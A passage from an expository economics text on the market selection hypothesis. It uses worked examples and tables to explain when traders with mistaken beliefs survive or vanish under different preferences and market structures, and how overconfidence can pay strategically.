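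If Ada is less accurate, the right-hand side grows without limit, and so does the gap in marginal utility. The effect on her consumption depends on relative risk aversion, the percentage by which marginal utility falls when consumption rises by 1 per cent. If relative risk aversion never exceeds 10, a gap of 100 in log marginal utility requires a gap of at least 10 in log consumption, so Ada consumes less than 1/20,000 of what Cleo does. As the gap widens, her share tends to zero. Kogan and colleagues prove that the market selection hypothesis holds whenever relative risk aversion is bounded. It also holds whenever total consumption stays between two positive limits.

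If neither is bounded, Ada can recover from near-extinction. In one example from Kogan and colleagues, utility is logarithmic when consumption is below one unit and exponential above that. With exponential utility, the gap between two people's log marginal utilities depends on the difference between their consumption rather than the ratio. The table uses the parameters from the paper's chart of this example and assumes that total consumption starts at 1. Total consumption then grows by about 1.9 per cent a year, and the log-likelihood gap between the traders widens by 0.125 a year. The figures assume average luck.

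| Year | Total consumption | Log-likelihood gap | Ada's share of consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 100 | 6.5 | 12.5 | 0.014% |
| 200 | 43 | 25 | 21% |
| 300 | 277 | 37.5 | 43% |
| 400 | 1,808 | 50 | 49% |

By year 200 Cleo consumes 25 units more than Ada, and by year 400 she consumes 50 more, but 50 units is then less than 3 per cent of total consumption. If the total rose by only 0.02 units a year, it would grow more slowly than the log-likelihood gap, and Ada would vanish.

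Survival therefore depends on whether risk aversion rises faster than the evidence against the mistaken trader accumulates. When the economy grows at a steady percentage rate and the forecast error is constant, the dividing line is the logarithm of consumption. Ada vanishes if relative risk aversion rises more slowly than that and survives if it rises faster. (This assumes that people are willing to risk more money, in absolute terms, as they get richer.) Kogan and colleagues illustrate the point with a relative risk aversion of

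(1 + consumption)^*α*

Ada vanishes if *α* is zero, which gives ordinary logarithmic utility, but survives if *α* is even slightly positive. They conclude that constant relative risk aversion, which most models assume, is a knife-edge case.

For small values of *α*, however, the difference takes an extremely long time to appear. If *α* is 0.01, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and the log-likelihood gap widens as before, then Ada needs nearly 40,000 years to recover to a tenth of total consumption. The assumption is also strong, because it means that the fraction of their wealth people are willing to risk falls towards zero as they get richer.

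People who judge their consumption against a habit level can be highly risk averse without being rich. Kogan and colleagues give an example in which the habit level is last period's total consumption. The mistaken trader vanishes if consumption growth stays within fixed limits, but survives if huge jumps in consumption are common enough. In the example, these jumps are so large that average growth is infinite.

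### Separating caution from saving

Borovička uses recursive preferences, which separate two traits that *γ* controls together in power utility. Here *γ* measures only caution, and the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, *ψ*, measures how readily people postpone consumption when they expect a high return. Power utility is the special case in which *ψ* equals 1/*γ*.

Suppose that Ada overestimates annual growth by *e*, and that log total consumption has volatility *σ*. She can't vanish if her wealth grows faster than Cleo's whenever she is very poor. Cleo then sets the prices, so it is possible to calculate Ada's growth exactly. QuantEcon's *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics under Recursive Preferences*, an online lecture on Borovička's paper, derives formulas for two effects. In the notation used here, they are

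gain from portfolio returns = *e*(1 − 1/*γ*) − *e*² ÷ (2*γ*²*σ*²)

gain from saving = (*ψ* − 1)(*e* + *e*² ÷ (2*γσ*²))

Ada's optimism leads her to hold more of the risky asset than Cleo, which earns her an extra *e* a year in risk premium. The remaining portfolio terms are the loss from her more volatile wealth. In the second formula, the bracket is how much better Ada expects her investments to do than Cleo's, after allowing for risk. If *ψ* is above one, this apparent opportunity makes her save more. If *ψ* is below one, she feels richer and spends more. If it is exactly one, she spends the same fraction of her wealth as Cleo.

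With power utility, the two gains add up to −*e*² ÷ (2*γσ*²), which is minus Ada's relative entropy divided by *γ*, so she always loses ground.

When the parameters are separate, the outcome depends on *κ* = *ψ* − 1/*γ*. Repeating the calculation for a very poor Cleo, who faces prices set by Ada, gives the other condition. If *κ* is positive and Ada is an optimist,

Cleo survives if *e* > 2*γκσ*² ÷ (1 + *κ*)

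Ada survives if *e* < 2*γκσ*² ÷ (1 − *κ*), or if *κ* is at least one

The table shows what this means when volatility is 3 per cent a year.

| *γ* | *ψ* | Only Ada survives if she overestimates growth by | Both survive if she overestimates it by | Only Cleo survives if Ada overestimates it by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | – | – | any amount |
| 10 | 0.5 | less than 0.51 points | 0.51 to 1.20 points | more than 1.20 points |
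| 10 | 1.5 | less than 1.05 points | more than 1.05 points | – |

The first row is ordinary power utility. In the other two, a little optimism is enough to drive out a trader who is right. Larger errors let Cleo survive because, when she is poor, Ada's prices look so wrong to her that she expects excellent returns. In the last row, each trader also saves more when poor to take advantage of the returns she expects, and Borovička says such a trader can "outsave" extinction. The traders' impatience and the average growth rate don't affect any of these thresholds.

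QuantEcon shows that both traders can survive only if *ψ* is above 1/*γ*. If *ψ* is below 1/*γ*, each trader may have a chance of ending up with all the wealth. Borovička explains that when risk aversion is low enough, a trader who has lost most of their wealth chooses such volatile investments that further large losses become likely, so early luck decides the winner. When risk aversion is high enough, the more optimistic trader always wins, because they hold more of the risky asset and high risk premiums raise their returns.

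In the last row, Ada's error has no upper limit. If she overestimated growth by 10 points, however, she would borrow to hold about twelve times her wealth in the risky asset when she was poor. The model allows this because prices move smoothly, so she can reduce her position after every small loss, but a sudden 9 per cent fall in the asset's price would bankrupt her.

Borovička notes that traders with different beliefs can also coexist when total consumption involves no risk and they merely bet on something they disagree about. This is close to the repeated bets in earlier sections. The terms in *e* alone then disappear, and a mistaken trader survives against a correct one if

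*ψ* > 1 + 1/*γ*

The size of the error doesn't matter here. A larger error makes the trader bet more recklessly, but it also makes them save more, and both effects grow with the square of the error. Many asset-pricing models use values of *ψ* and *γ* that allow coexistence, because those values help match observed returns. Matching returns is weaker evidence than observing that people save this much more when they think they have found a bargain.

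### A crowd that holds every forecast

Emil, who started out treating every probability as equally likely, did as well as a crowd of traders with logarithmic utility who together held every fixed forecast. *Market selection in large economies* gives an example in which such a crowd drives out traders who always know the correct probability.

An urn starts with one red ball and one white ball. In each round, someone draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. One group of traders sees inside the urn before every draw, so its forecasts are always correct. The other traders, the crowd, each have a fixed forecast of the probability of red, and some of them hold each value between zero and one. Their forecasts are all wrong because the contents of the urn keep changing. All the traders are equally patient, choose how much to save and have power utility with the same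 *γ*.

After *K* red draws in *t* rounds, the fraction of red balls is (*K* + 1)/(*t* + 2), which equals Emil's forecast. With logarithmic utility, the crowd as a whole therefore does as well as the informed group. If *γ* is below one, the crowd does better, because each member thinks the market has mispriced the claims they favour and saves more as a result. The informed traders agree with one another and have no such reason to save. Suppose both groups start with equal consumption, *γ* is 0.5 and 70 per cent of the draws are red. After 10,000 rounds the informed group consumes about 1.6 per cent as much as the crowd, and in the long run it vanishes.

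The price still becomes accurate. As balls accumulate, each new one changes the mixture less, so the fraction of red balls settles. Wealth moves to the people whose forecasts are closest to that fraction. They were lucky, since nobody could have known at the start where it would settle, but a crowd that holds every forecast is certain to include some people whose forecasts turn out to be close.

The example depends on this initial uncertainty. If the urn always contained 70 per cent red balls and the informed traders knew it, they would drive out the crowd whatever the value of *γ*, because the crowd would lose too much money on forecasts that were wrong from the start.

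### Influence without wealth

A trader with almost no wealth can have a large effect on prices by buying claims on rare disasters. Kogan and colleagues illustrate this in the 2004 paper with a one-round market. A stock pays a dividend between zero and one, and low dividends are unlikely. The other traders have logarithmic utility and correct beliefs. If they were the only traders, the stock would cost half as much as a bond that pays one unit for certain.

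The newcomer buys 99 per cent of everything there is to consume if the dividend is below 0.01, and just under 0.01 units if it is higher. This takes about 3 per cent of total wealth, yet it halves the price of the stock to about 0.25 bonds. A dividend below 0.01 has a probability of only 1 in 10,000, but the newcomer then leaves so little for the others that they would pay an enormous amount for one more unit. Nearly half the value of a bond now comes from its payment in these states, where the stock pays practically nothing. A newcomer with only 0.3 per cent of the wealth still roughly halves the price if the disaster is correspondingly rarer.

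Pessimists buy such claims of their own accord. Suppose the traders in the market with a fixed end date have logarithmic utility, the market lasts 400 years and volatility is 15 per cent. True growth is 5 per cent a year, but Ada thinks it is 0.5 per cent. With average luck, she has about 0.1 per cent of the wealth after 150 years. The stock's expected return per unit of risk is still about 0.45, three times what it would be without her. Its price, measured in bonds that pay out at the end, is only about a ninetieth of what it would be if everyone were right.

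The pessimist's influence lasts until about year 200. In general, a pessimist affects the price for a fraction 2 ÷ (2*γ* − *η*) of the market's life. These large effects therefore depend on payoffs in the very distant future. Optimists who vanish have no such lasting influence in this model, because they bet on booms, when an extra unit of consumption is worth little.

*Price Impact and Portfolio Impact* (Cvitanić and Malamud, 2010) shows that a trader affects prices in the long run if and only if the trader survives when each state is weighted by the price of a claim on it instead of by its true probability. Prices can give rare disasters much more weight than their true probabilities do. When traders also differ in risk aversion, even optimists who do not survive can affect prices. With more than two traders, one who neither survives nor affects prices can still change what another trader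 chooses to hold. The relevant weights for this effect are the prices multiplied by that other trader's wealth.

When traders consume at every date, it is harder to find cases where a trader affects prices without surviving. Kogan and colleagues prove that if relative risk aversion is bounded, a trader with inferior forecasts eventually stops affecting the prices of claims that pay a fixed time ahead. If it is unbounded, the volatility of the trader's share of consumption can matter more for prices than the size of that share. In one of their examples, the consumption of a trader who does not survive keeps fluctuating within a fixed range while total consumption grows. The fluctuations become a negligible fraction of the total, but they still move prices because the other trader has become so risk-averse.

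Traders can also survive without affecting prices in the long run. In *Survival with Ambiguity*, Guerdjikova and Sciubba (2012) show this for consumers who dislike not knowing the probabilities, if total consumption is certain or the uncertainty about probabilities fades over time. Other traders insure these consumers fully, so the consumers behave as if they had correct beliefs.

### Long-term bonds and errors that cancel

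The proof that inferior forecasters lose their influence on prices applies to claims that pay off a fixed time ahead. Cvitanić and Malamud show that even with power utility, traders who vanish can affect the prices of assets with very long maturities. Majumdar (2026), in *Physical Extinction and Long-Run Pricing under Time-Varying Beliefs*, calculates how much these traders affect bond prices when the forecast error changes over time.

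The traders consume throughout and have the same discount rate and power utility. Cleo is always right. Ada follows a schedule of forecasts fixed in advance and never changes it in response to what happens. At time *t* she overestimates growth by *η*ₜ*σ*², or underestimates it if *η*ₜ is negative. Two running totals summarise her errors:

*A*ₜ = ∫₀ᵗ *η*ₛ² d*s*

*H*ₜ = ∫₀ᵗ *η*ₛ d*s*

Ada's share of consumption tends to zero if and only if *A*ₜ grows without limit. When it does, the log of her consumption relative to Cleo's falls by about *σ*²*A*ₜ ÷ (2*γ*) in total. The weight of her beliefs in today's price of a bond that matures at *T* depends on *H* instead:

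weight = *w*^*γ* *e*^(−*γσ*²*H*_*T*) ÷ (1 + *w*^*γ* *e*^(−*γσ*²*H*_*T*))

Here *w* is Ada's consumption today divided by Cleo's. The formula is exact for logarithmic utility, and for other values of *γ* it is an approximation that improves as the squared errors accumulate up to maturity.

The signs of Ada's errors matter for bonds because a bond is most valuable if total consumption is low when it matures. Her estimate of that chance depends on the growth she expects over the whole period until then, so a few years of optimism can cancel a few years of pessimism. The effects on her wealth don't cancel, because she makes bad bets both when she is optimistic and when she is pessimistic.

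The table applies the formula to three schedules, assuming that utility is logarithmic, volatility is 15 per cent and Ada's share of consumption is currently 5 per cent. Majumdar studies the last two schedules. *A*ₜ grows without limit under all three, so Ada always vanishes.

| Ada's forecast of growth | Her weight in a 15-year bond | Her weight in a 25-year bond | Her weight in ever more distant bonds |
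|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 point too low | 5.8% | 6.3% | tends to 100% |
| 3.4 points too low at first, with the error fading like 1/√(1 + *t*) | 6.1% | 6.5% | tends to 100% |
| Between 4.5 points too high and 4.5 points too low, in a 20-year cycle | 5.7% | 4.4% | keeps moving between 4.4% and 5.7% |

Majumdar uses the cycle to imitate professional forecasters, who tend to be too optimistic about recessions and too pessimistic about recoveries. Under this schedule, neither Ada's weight nor bond returns settle as maturity increases. Bond yields still converge, because the effect of a bounded price difference on the annual rate shrinks toward zero as maturity increases. An observer therefore can't tell from yields alone whether her weight has settled.

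In the cyclical case, the weights in the table are based on Ada's current 5 per cent share of consumption. At a later date, the formula uses her share at that date and only the errors still to come before maturity. After 100 years of average luck, her share is about 0.55 per cent and her weight in bonds of any maturity is between 0.48 and 0.64 per cent. Her influence on newly quoted prices therefore disappears as her wealth does.

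If Ada is instead permanently pessimistic, with a forecast that is always one point too low, her beliefs dominate bond prices beyond some maturity, however poor she becomes. The yield on the most distant bonds is one point lower than it would be if everyone were right. But these maturities are very long. When she has 5 per cent of consumption, her beliefs have half the weight in the price of a bond with about 290 years to maturity. Once her share has fallen to 0.1 per cent, they have that much weight only in bonds with at least 690 years or so to maturity.

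## How missing assets, borrowing limits and new entrants protect mistaken traders

In a complete market, a mistaken trader can lose everything because she can sell all her future income. If nobody trades the claims she would need to sell it, or if lenders limit how much of it she can promise, she may keep part of that income however bad her forecasts are. When claims are missing, a mistaken trader can also outlast an accurate one by saving more.

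### Optimists who save more

In a simple example by Blume and Easley, there are two possible states, but only one ever occurs. The only asset doubles the money invested in it in the state that always occurs and would triple it in the other. Cleo knows which state will occur. Ada is certain it will be the other one, however often she is wrong. They start with equal wealth and have no later income. Both have a discount factor of about 0.354 (one over the square root of 8) and power utility with a *γ* of one half. A third trader, who also knows the truth, sells them the asset.

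With these preferences, someone who expects their money to grow by a factor of *R* each round saves a fraction *R*/8 of their wealth.

| | Cleo (correct) | Ada (optimist) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected growth factor of money invested | 2 | 3 |
| Fraction of wealth saved | 1/4 | 3/8 |
| Actual growth factor of money invested | 2 | 2 |
| Wealth after one round, as a fraction of wealth before | 1/2 | 3/4 |

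Ada's wealth grows by half relative to Cleo's every round, so after ten rounds she is almost 58 times richer. Both hold the same asset and earn the same return, which leaves saving as the only difference between them. (Both also spend faster than they earn, so they become poor relative to the seller, who has new income every round. Ada wins only against Cleo.)

Cleo can't profit from Ada's mistake because there is no way to bet on one state alone. If there were, she could sell Ada claims on the state that never occurs. Blume and Easley's 2006 paper has a more complicated version in which the traders regard some of the same states as possible. Adding the missing claims to that market ruins the mistaken trader and lets the accurate ones survive. Accurate traders can also vanish because optimists push an asset's price too high. The accurate traders expect a poor return, so they consume more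 now and save less, which is the best choice by their own standards.

The example depends on *γ* being below one. With logarithmic utility, both traders would save the same fraction and neither would gain on the other. With a *γ* of 2, Ada would feel richer and save 18 per cent less than Cleo, so Cleo would outlast her. A trader who underestimated the return would outlast them both. Blume and Easley therefore conclude that utility functions can matter for survival when markets are incomplete.

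### An accurate trader who vanishes when nobody is wrong

Blume and Easley's examples suggest that mistaken traders survive because their wrong beliefs lead them to save more. *Consumption Dynamics in General Equilibrium* (Beker and Chattopadhyay, 2009) shows that a trader can vanish even if everyone's beliefs are correct.

In their example, total income varies at random from round to round. Cleo has logarithmic utility and some initial wealth but no later income. All later income goes to Hugo, who has power utility with a *γ* other than one. The only asset pays out in proportion to total income. Both traders know the probabilities and are equally patient.

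Suppose income is 1 or 2 with equal probability and Hugo's *γ* is 3. Cleo reinvests the same fraction of her wealth every round. Once she is poor, Hugo's demand sets the price. He is much keener to save when his income is high, so the asset costs eight times as much in a high-income round as in a low-income one, although it pays Cleo only twice as much. She ends up with 60 per cent more units after a low-income round and 60 per cent fewer after a high-income one. One round of each kind leaves her with 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 of what she had, so her holdings shrink by about 20 per cent a round in the long run.

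In a complete market, Cleo could buy separate claims on high and low income, and neither trader would vanish. Here she vanishes unless her discount factor is at least 1.25 times Hugo's, which is impossible if his is 0.8 or more. If they are equally patient, Cleo vanishes whenever Hugo thinks low income has a probability above one third, even if he wrongly considers it certain.

Beker and Chattopadhyay conclude that no measure of accuracy can determine who survives in such a market, because Cleo's beliefs are perfectly accurate. They also point out that the market in Blume and Easley's example would be complete if the traders agreed, so that example can't separate the effect of wrong beliefs from the effect of missing assets.

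A general theorem covers two traders and one asset that lasts for one round. If the missing claims continue to matter forever, either one trader's consumption tends to zero, or each trader's consumption comes arbitrarily close to zero infinitely often. But the theorem requires that neither trader's probability for the observed history become negligible relative to the other's, so it does not apply when one trader has a wrong fixed forecast and the other has a correct one.

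### Income that a trader cannot lose

Another of Beker and Chattopadhyay's theorems does cover a trader like Ada. It applies when debts stay within some limit and incomes depend on a state that moves between finitely many values with fixed probabilities. For most such patterns of income, a trader whose income is always positive does not vanish, whatever their discount factor and even if their forecast is permanently wrong. The proof relies on the same state sometimes recurring for a very long time. During such a run, a trader's debt moves steadily away from the one level they can sustain in that state, unless it is exactly at that level. If the trader were vanishing, their debt would eventually break the limit.

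A tight borrowing limit protects Ada more directly. Suppose she earns 50 a round forever and the interest rate is 5 per cent a round. In a complete market she can owe up to about 1,000, the present value of her future income, and enough bad bets will bring her debt close to that. If lenders never let her owe more than 400, interest costs her at most 20 a round and she can always spend at least 30. The income she receives each round also lets her keep betting on her forecast.

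When the only asset is a riskless bond, a mistaken trader may gain wealth. *Market Selection with Differential Financial Constraints* (Guerdjikova and Quiggin, 2019) cites a 2014 result by Cogley, Sargent and Tsyrennikov that, in a growing economy with a bond, a Bayesian learner need not vanish against traders who know the truth. In a complete market, a trader who is too pessimistic about the economy buys claims that pay out in bad times and usually loses the money. If the market offers only a bond, the same pessimist can prepare for bad times only by saving more, and the bond repays those savings in good times as well as bad. Wealth then moves towards the pessimist and away from better-informed traders, who see less reason to save.

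### Mistakes that do not affect trades

*Belief Heterogeneity and Survival in Incomplete Markets* (Coury and Sciubba, 2009) shows that many different beliefs can lead a trader in an incomplete market to make exactly the same trades.

Suppose there are three equally likely states and the only asset is a riskless bond. A trader decides how much to save by comparing what an extra unit is worth to them now with what they expect it to be worth next round. Say it will be worth 1, 2 or 3 next round, depending on the state. Its expected value is 2 for a trader with correct beliefs, but also for one who gives the middle state a probability of 98 per cent and the others 1 per cent each, and for one who gives the middle state 2 per cent and the others 49 per cent each. All three therefore save the same amount. In a complete market they would make different bets, and the two with inaccurate beliefs would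 lose to the one with correct beliefs.

Any trader who survives in such a market would therefore have survived just as well with some seriously wrong beliefs. Guerdjikova and Quiggin point out that these beliefs leave everyone's consumption as it would be if all traders were right.

Coury and Sciubba also construct cases in which the surviving trader's mistake does affect prices. The trader is less patient than an accurate rival, but has beliefs that exactly offset the impatience, so the two don't trade. In the bond example, a discount factor of 0.90 instead of 0.95 makes the trader want to borrow. Believing that the worst state has a probability of about 39 per cent and the best about 28 per cent makes the trader want to save more by the same amount. The trader therefore neither borrows nor lends, and lives on their own income. If they learned the truth, they would try to borrow and the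 interest rate would change.

Coury and Sciubba prove that mistaken traders can survive, but they choose the mistaken beliefs to produce that outcome, so their results don't show that a typical mistaken trader would survive.

### Traders with different sets of assets

Some traders have access to more assets than others. Pension funds and trustees often have to stick to certain types of investment, and many households own no shares. Guerdjikova and Quiggin study traders who each have access to their own set of assets, in a model where all trading takes place before the first round.

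Suppose one trader can buy separate claims on a team winning, drawing or losing a match, while another can only bet on whether it wins. The second trader has a coarser set of assets than the first. Guerdjikova and Quiggin prove that, as long as the restrictions matter, a trader survives if their survival index is at least as high as that of every trader with a finer set, even if traders with coarser sets have higher indices.

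If Cleo can only bet on whether the team wins and Ada can bet on everything, both survive, even if Ada's forecasts are poor. Suppose Ada's income is 3 after a draw and 1 after a loss. Cleo can only buy claims that pay the same in both cases, so Ada can sell her at most 1 unit and always has at least 2 left after a draw. If Cleo could bet on everything and Ada only on whether the team wins, Ada would not survive with poor forecasts and the same patience as Cleo.

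If each trader can trade between a pair of states that no one else can trade between, all of them survive, whatever their beliefs and patience. But if an unrestricted trader with correct beliefs joins them, the only original traders who survive are those who also have correct beliefs and are equally patient. Guerdjikova and Quiggin add that when traders trade every round, survival depends on more than fixed characteristics such as beliefs and patience, but they say their main conclusions still hold.

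This implies that giving people more ways to invest can ruin them. Consider a trader who knows that the team wins 70 per cent of the time but wrongly thinks draws are twice as likely as losses. If the trader can only bet on whether the team wins, and earns the same after a draw as after a loss, the mistake does no harm. If they can also trade separate claims on draws and losses, the relative entropy of their beliefs is about 0.018 a round. With logarithmic utility, their consumption then halves relative to Cleo's about every 40 rounds. They would also vanish if they had to learn how common draws are, as Fay did. Guerdjikova and Quiggin suggest that something similar could happen when a company replaces a guaranteed pension with one whose members choose their own investments.

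### The welfare case for limiting bets

Economists usually defend complete markets because they lead to Pareto-optimal allocations. In *A Case for Incomplete Markets*, Blume, Cogley and colleagues (2015) object that this standard is based on each person's own beliefs about their prospects, even though people who disagree can't all be right.

A plan to renovate a pedestrian mall in Ithaca, New York, illustrates the problem. Half the town wants the renovation because they think it will attract crowds of tourists, and the other half because they think it will make the centre more pleasant without attracting crowds. Everyone supports the plan, but half of them are bound to be disappointed. The philosopher Philippe Mongin calls this "spurious unanimity".

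Blume and colleagues therefore judge allocations by the true probabilities. One allocation is a true Pareto improvement on another if it makes someone better off and nobody worse off when everyone's expected utility is calculated with those probabilities. They prove that if two people disagree about how likely some history is, a complete market in which both consume never reaches a true Pareto optimum, whatever the truth is. In a true optimum, the ratio of their marginal utilities is the same for every history of a given length, but under the efficiency condition their disagreement makes this ratio vary.

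They also prove that when people are equally patient, a true optimum keeps everyone's consumption above some positive level. By this standard, an outcome in which betting ruins a trader is always inefficient, even though the trader agreed to every bet.

Blume and colleagues describe a single round with two traders who have logarithmic utility and share one unit of consumption. One thinks a coin has a 0.6 probability of landing heads, and the other thinks the probability is 0.4. In a complete market, the first ends up with 0.6 after heads and 0.4 after tails, and the second with the reverse. If the coin is fair, these bets are as good for each trader as receiving 0.49 for certain, although each expected the equivalent of 0.51. Sharing the unit equally would have given each of them 0.50.

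Equal sharing is a true Pareto improvement only if the true probability of heads is between about 0.45 and 0.55. Outside that range, one of the traders is close enough to the truth to gain from betting. Because regulators don't know the true probability either, Blume and colleagues simulate markets with a range of possible values. They compare complete markets with markets that have transaction costs, borrowing limits or fewer assets. They look for true Pareto improvements and also consider the welfare of the worst-off person and a weighted sum of everyone's expected utility. They report that restricted markets do better than complete ones in much of the range.

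Whether a ban on betting counts as an improvement depends on the standard used. In the coin example, the sum of the two traders' expected utilities is higher with equal sharing than with betting, whatever the true probability, because an equal split maximises the sum of two logarithms. A ban would therefore pass a test based on this sum even when it took money from an accurate trader to protect a mistaken one. Brunnermeier and colleagues propose a stricter test, requiring everyone to gain under every probability in the range spanned by the traders' beliefs. Equal sharing fails that test here because the range runs from 0.4 to 0.6.

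The main objection to limits on trade is that they also prevent people from insuring themselves. Changing the traders' incomes in the same example shows this. Suppose the coin is fair, and in the second column one trader earns 0.9 after heads and 0.1 after tails, while the other earns the reverse. For each arrangement, the table gives the guaranteed amount that would be just as good for each trader.

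| | Both always earn 0.5 | Each earns 0.9 or 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| No trade | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Complete market | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Insurance but no bets | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A ban on trade leaves each trader better off by the equivalent of 0.01 when incomes are steady, and worse off by 0.19 when incomes are risky. The ideal rule would allow insurance and forbid bets, but both use the same claims, so a regulator would need to know each trader's income to tell them apart.

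Guerdjikova and Quiggin find that restrictions on some traders can also leave unrestricted traders only partly insured. They suggest setting different restrictions for different types of investor, to stop mistaken investors from ruining themselves while preserving as much useful trade as possible.

### New traders with new mistakes

Missing assets and borrowing limits keep individual traders solvent. Mistaken beliefs can also persist because new traders who hold them keep entering the market. In their 1991 paper, De Long and colleagues made the stronger claim that noise traders could thrive as a group even if each eventually lost their share of the wealth, because a lucky few would become extremely rich.

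Blume and Easley rebut this argument with a market in which every trader bets on their own coin and a correct bet pays double. If each coin lands heads with probability 0.7, the average wealth of an infinite crowd of people like Ada grows by 24 per cent a round before consumption, compared with only 16 per cent for an infinite crowd of people like Cleo. But in any finite crowd, Ada's group eventually has too few lucky members to keep the average up, and its share of the wealth tends to zero. The same happens to any fixed group of mistaken traders if every member's share tends to zero.

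Bouchaud and Farmer (2020), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi-Non-Ergodicity & Wealth Inequality*, study a market whose members change. Each week an event either occurs or does not, and its true probability equals the average of everyone's beliefs, with each person counted equally. The market is complete and traders have logarithmic utility, so bets and prices work as they did for Ada and Ben. Traders then update their beliefs:

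new belief = (1 − *λ*) × old belief + *λ* × (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it did not)

Each trader has the same small chance of dying every week, set so that traders live for 50 years on average. When one dies, a newcomer enters with average wealth and a belief drawn at random between zero and one. In the main version *λ* is about 0.02, so traders rely mostly on roughly the past year.

In a simulation where traders lived forever and gave equal weight to everything they had seen, almost all disagreement disappeared within 75 rounds, though the probability they settled on differed between runs. When traders die and new ones enter, disagreement never ends. The standard deviation of beliefs is typically about 4 percentage points, even though only about 2 per cent of traders are in their first year.

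Turnover also limits how much a trader can gain from accurate beliefs, because nobody inherits a fortune built on good forecasts. But most of the advantage disappears long before a trader dies, because survivors all update on the same events and the gap between any two survivors' beliefs halves about every 35 weeks. Bouchaud and Farmer attribute the lasting disagreement to the newcomers' random beliefs.

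Newcomers with poor forecasts still lose money because of them. Suppose the true probability stays near one half and a newcomer starts with a belief that is 0.2 too high. By the time that belief has caught up with the truth, the newcomer's wealth relative to that of an older trader who was right all along has typically fallen by about seven-eighths, a drop of about 2 in log wealth. The model therefore keeps mistaken beliefs in the market by replacing the people who hold them with new ones, without protecting anyone from losses.

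Bouchaud and Farmer conclude that markets don't favour accurate beliefs in this setting, and that the price doesn't reveal the true probability because wealthier people's beliefs have more influence on it. In their model, the true probability is the average of people's beliefs, so the conclusion doesn't directly apply to events whose probability is independent of what people believe. Bouchaud (2026), in *Non-Equilibrium Economics*, describes models of this kind as "plausible generative scenarios" rather than established truths.

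Toda (2026) disputes inequality figures that Bouchaud and Farmer had presented as realistic, in a September comment, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi Nonergodicity, and Wealth Inequality*. Bouchaud and Farmer had reported a Gini coefficient of 0.7 (zero is perfect equality, and one means a single person owns everything) and median wealth equal to 39 per cent of the average. Toda found that before calculating these figures, their program had averaged wealth over 250 dates for each position in the population, combining the fortunes of people who had held that position one after another. When he measured everyone's wealth on a single date in the same simulation, the Gini coefficient was 0.883 and median wealth was about 0.5 per cent of the average.

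Toda also rejects the argument that the largest fortunes follow a power law with an exponent of about 1.4. The argument assumes that traders' returns don't depend on how wealth is distributed, but in the model they do, because the distribution of wealth determines the price. Even under the argument's own assumptions, its formulas give exponents of about 1.04 and 1.00, not 1.4. He doesn't dispute the basic mechanism, and accepts that learning and turnover together can sustain disagreement and produce great inequality.

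## When a large trader gains by committing to a wrong belief

In the models so far, each trader was too small to affect the price, so nobody had to plan around anyone else's mistakes. If Ada is large enough to move the price, her competitors must take her expected trades into account. A belief that makes her trade more can lead them to trade less, and she may gain more from this than she loses by being wrong.

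### A rival who makes room

Suppose an asset is worth 12 more than its current price, and only Ada and Cleo know that it is underpriced. Each unit that either of them buys raises the price they both pay by 1. If Ada buys *x*₁ units and Cleo buys *x*₂, each earns

(12 − *x*₁ − *x*₂) × her own quantity

Each buys the quantity that maximises her expected profit, given what the other buys. Cleo knows that the figure is 12, so she buys (12 − *x*₁)/2. If Ada knows it too, each buys 4 and earns 16.

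Now suppose Ada believes the figure is 15 and nothing will change her mind. She buys half of 15 − *x*₂, and both traders' rules hold only if she buys 6 and Cleo buys 3. Ada then earns 18 and Cleo earns 9.

| Ada believes | Cleo believes | Ada buys | Cleo buys | Ada earns | Cleo earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 12 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 25 |
| 12 | 12 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 15 | 12 | 6 | 3 | 18 | 9 |
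| 18 | 12 | 8 | 2 | 16 | 4 |
| 24 | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 15 | 15 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 10 |

A moderate overestimate pays because Cleo yields to it. If she went on buying 4, Ada would buy 5.5 and earn only 13.75. More generally, if Ada overestimates the figure by *e*, she earns

16 − *e*²/4 if Cleo keeps buying 4

16 + 4*e*/3 − 2*e*²/9 if Cleo responds

When Ada's error *e* is small, she loses little by buying the wrong amount, because that loss depends on the square of *e*, while her gain from Cleo's response is proportional to *e*. Her net gain is largest when *e* is 3 and disappears when *e* reaches 6. When *e* is 24, Ada buys so much that nobody makes any profit.

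The gain also disappears if Cleo is equally committed to 15, since each then earns 10 instead of the 16 she would earn if both were right. But neither would gain by correcting her belief alone, because she would then earn 9. The two are in a prisoner's dilemma, since each does better by being wrong whatever the other believes.

### Overconfident fund managers

*Speculation Duopoly with Agreement to Disagree* (Kyle and Wang, 1997) shows the same dilemma in a financial market. Two informed traders each receive a noisy signal of what an asset is worth. A market maker sees only the combined total of their orders and those of people who trade for unrelated reasons, and sets the price from it. An overconfident trader thinks their signal is more precise than it is, so they trade more on it. Their rival knows this and trades less.

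Kyle and Wang show that an overconfident trader can earn a higher expected profit than a rational rival, and more than the same trader would earn by being rational. They compare overconfidence to a commitment device in a Cournot duopoly, a market like Ada and Cleo's in which two firms choose quantities. For some parameter values, two competing funds both hire overconfident managers and are worse off than if neither had.

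The dilemma also arises in a simpler version where both traders see the same signal. Suppose an overconfident trader reads a quarter too much into every signal, as Ada did when she took 12 for 15, and the market maker knows this. Compared with the case where both traders are rational, a single overconfident trader earns about 22 per cent more and the rival earns 39 per cent less. If both are overconfident, each earns 21 per cent less. A single overconfident trader gains more here than Ada did because the market maker also responds. Overconfident orders contain less information per unit, so the market maker moves the price less for each unit ordered.

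The result depends on assumptions as well as parameter values. Palomino and Sadrieh (2003), in *Overconfidence and Delegated Portfolio Management*, note that Kyle and Wang's advice to funds implicitly assumes that rivals can observe a manager's overconfidence and that managers want what their employers want. They add that overconfidence lowers expected returns if traders with market power do not trade simultaneously.

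When the fund designs the manager's contract, Palomino and Sadrieh find conditions under which overconfident and rational managers trade identically. The fund may still save money by hiring an overconfident manager, who expects to perform well and so accepts a contract that a rational manager would refuse. But an overconfident manager who also overrates their other job prospects may cost more.

### Why selection can favour small errors

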